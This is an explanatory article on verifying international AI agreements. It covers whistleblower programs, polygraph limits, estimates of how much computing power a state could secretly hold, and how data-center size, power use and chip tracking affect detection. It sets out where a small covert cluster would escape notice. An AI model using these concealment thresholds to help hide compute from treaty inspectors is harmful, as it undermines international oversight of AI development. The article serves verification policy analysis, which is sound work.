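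World leaders could declare that joining a covert AI project is a serious offense even if a superior orders it. In 1973 the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role. A similar order might help a researcher who has doubts about a project but assumes someone senior approved it.

How well interviews work depends on whether people can lie convincingly. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even with a fairly good test, most of the people flagged would be innocent if very few of those questioned were violators. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose inspectors questioned 5,000 researchers, 30 of whom were in a hidden program, using a test that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. The test would flag 24 people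 from the program and 497 innocent ones.

Inspectors could still use such results to decide where to look next. The paper proposes international search warrants for computers and files, because researchers usually need to write down their ideas and results. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets states demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, though no state has ever done so.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. National intelligence agencies can act without the other side's cooperation, but other countries may find it hard to check the agencies' reports. A government with a source inside a hidden program might have to choose between proving its accusation and protecting the source.

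AI may also change espionage. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure, so that human sources become more important. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will carry out operations. Human sources could therefore become harder to meet.

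### How much computing power a covert project could hide

In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which includes one of the most detailed recent estimates of the size of a covert AI project. *Plan A* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both could inspect.

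The supplement on covert projects to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, as quoted in a reader's comment on the plan, estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) if it began a year before the agreement. The estimate covers chips rather than people, and assumes that both countries act competently and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The central estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It doesn't allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

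Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the two governments could expect to locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the other 1.5% would take more than ten years to build AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Its author helped write parts of the plan, so this isn't an independent assessment.

The time estimate depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project thinks a tenth of the computing power would make the final, AI-driven stage of progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. It says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

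At the earlier estimate of 10 to 25 permanent staff per 10,000 chips, a project with 1.5 million H100s would employ 1,500 to 3,750 people in its data centers. Newer chips would reduce this number, because each does the work of several H100s. Any of these employees could reveal the site, even though few would have to know the project's purpose.

### When only a few dozen people know

A rebuild with AI agents might have only nine to 33 staff who know the secret. Even at 100 times the PRISM rate, Grimes' formula gives them only a 2% to 7% chance of exposure over five years. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also argues that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. A state could also choose 20 people much more carefully than 300 and keep them all at one site.

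Inspectors would then have to rely more on finding chips, power supplies and buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how quickly the physical signs fade as a data center gets smaller:

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large water-cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
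| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

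The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations for a training run. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so a hundred of them would reach the limit in about ten months, and they would fit in the container. A run 100 times larger would need 10,000 H100s for just as long, and satellites become useful for detection at about that size. Physical detection therefore works much better against a run far above the limit than against one that barely exceeds it.

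Power records have similar limits. Millions of businesses use as much electricity as 100 H100s do. A 10 MW site stands out more, but cryptocurrency miners and some factories also use that much power day and night. A state might also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

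Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for them afterward. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a large hidden project, but an agreement that controlled new chips would at least stop the number of untraced chips from growing.

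A small site is harder to detect physically, and it also has fewer employees and neighbors who might report it. A program with 20 researchers and 1,000 chips would be hard to find by either method. It would have far less computing power than the leading companies have now, but it might not need as much just to rebuild an existing model.

Research on better training methods leaves even less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty wouldn't require the owner to register a cluster that small. Inspectors would have to depend mostly on information from the few people doing the research, or from someone who knew them.
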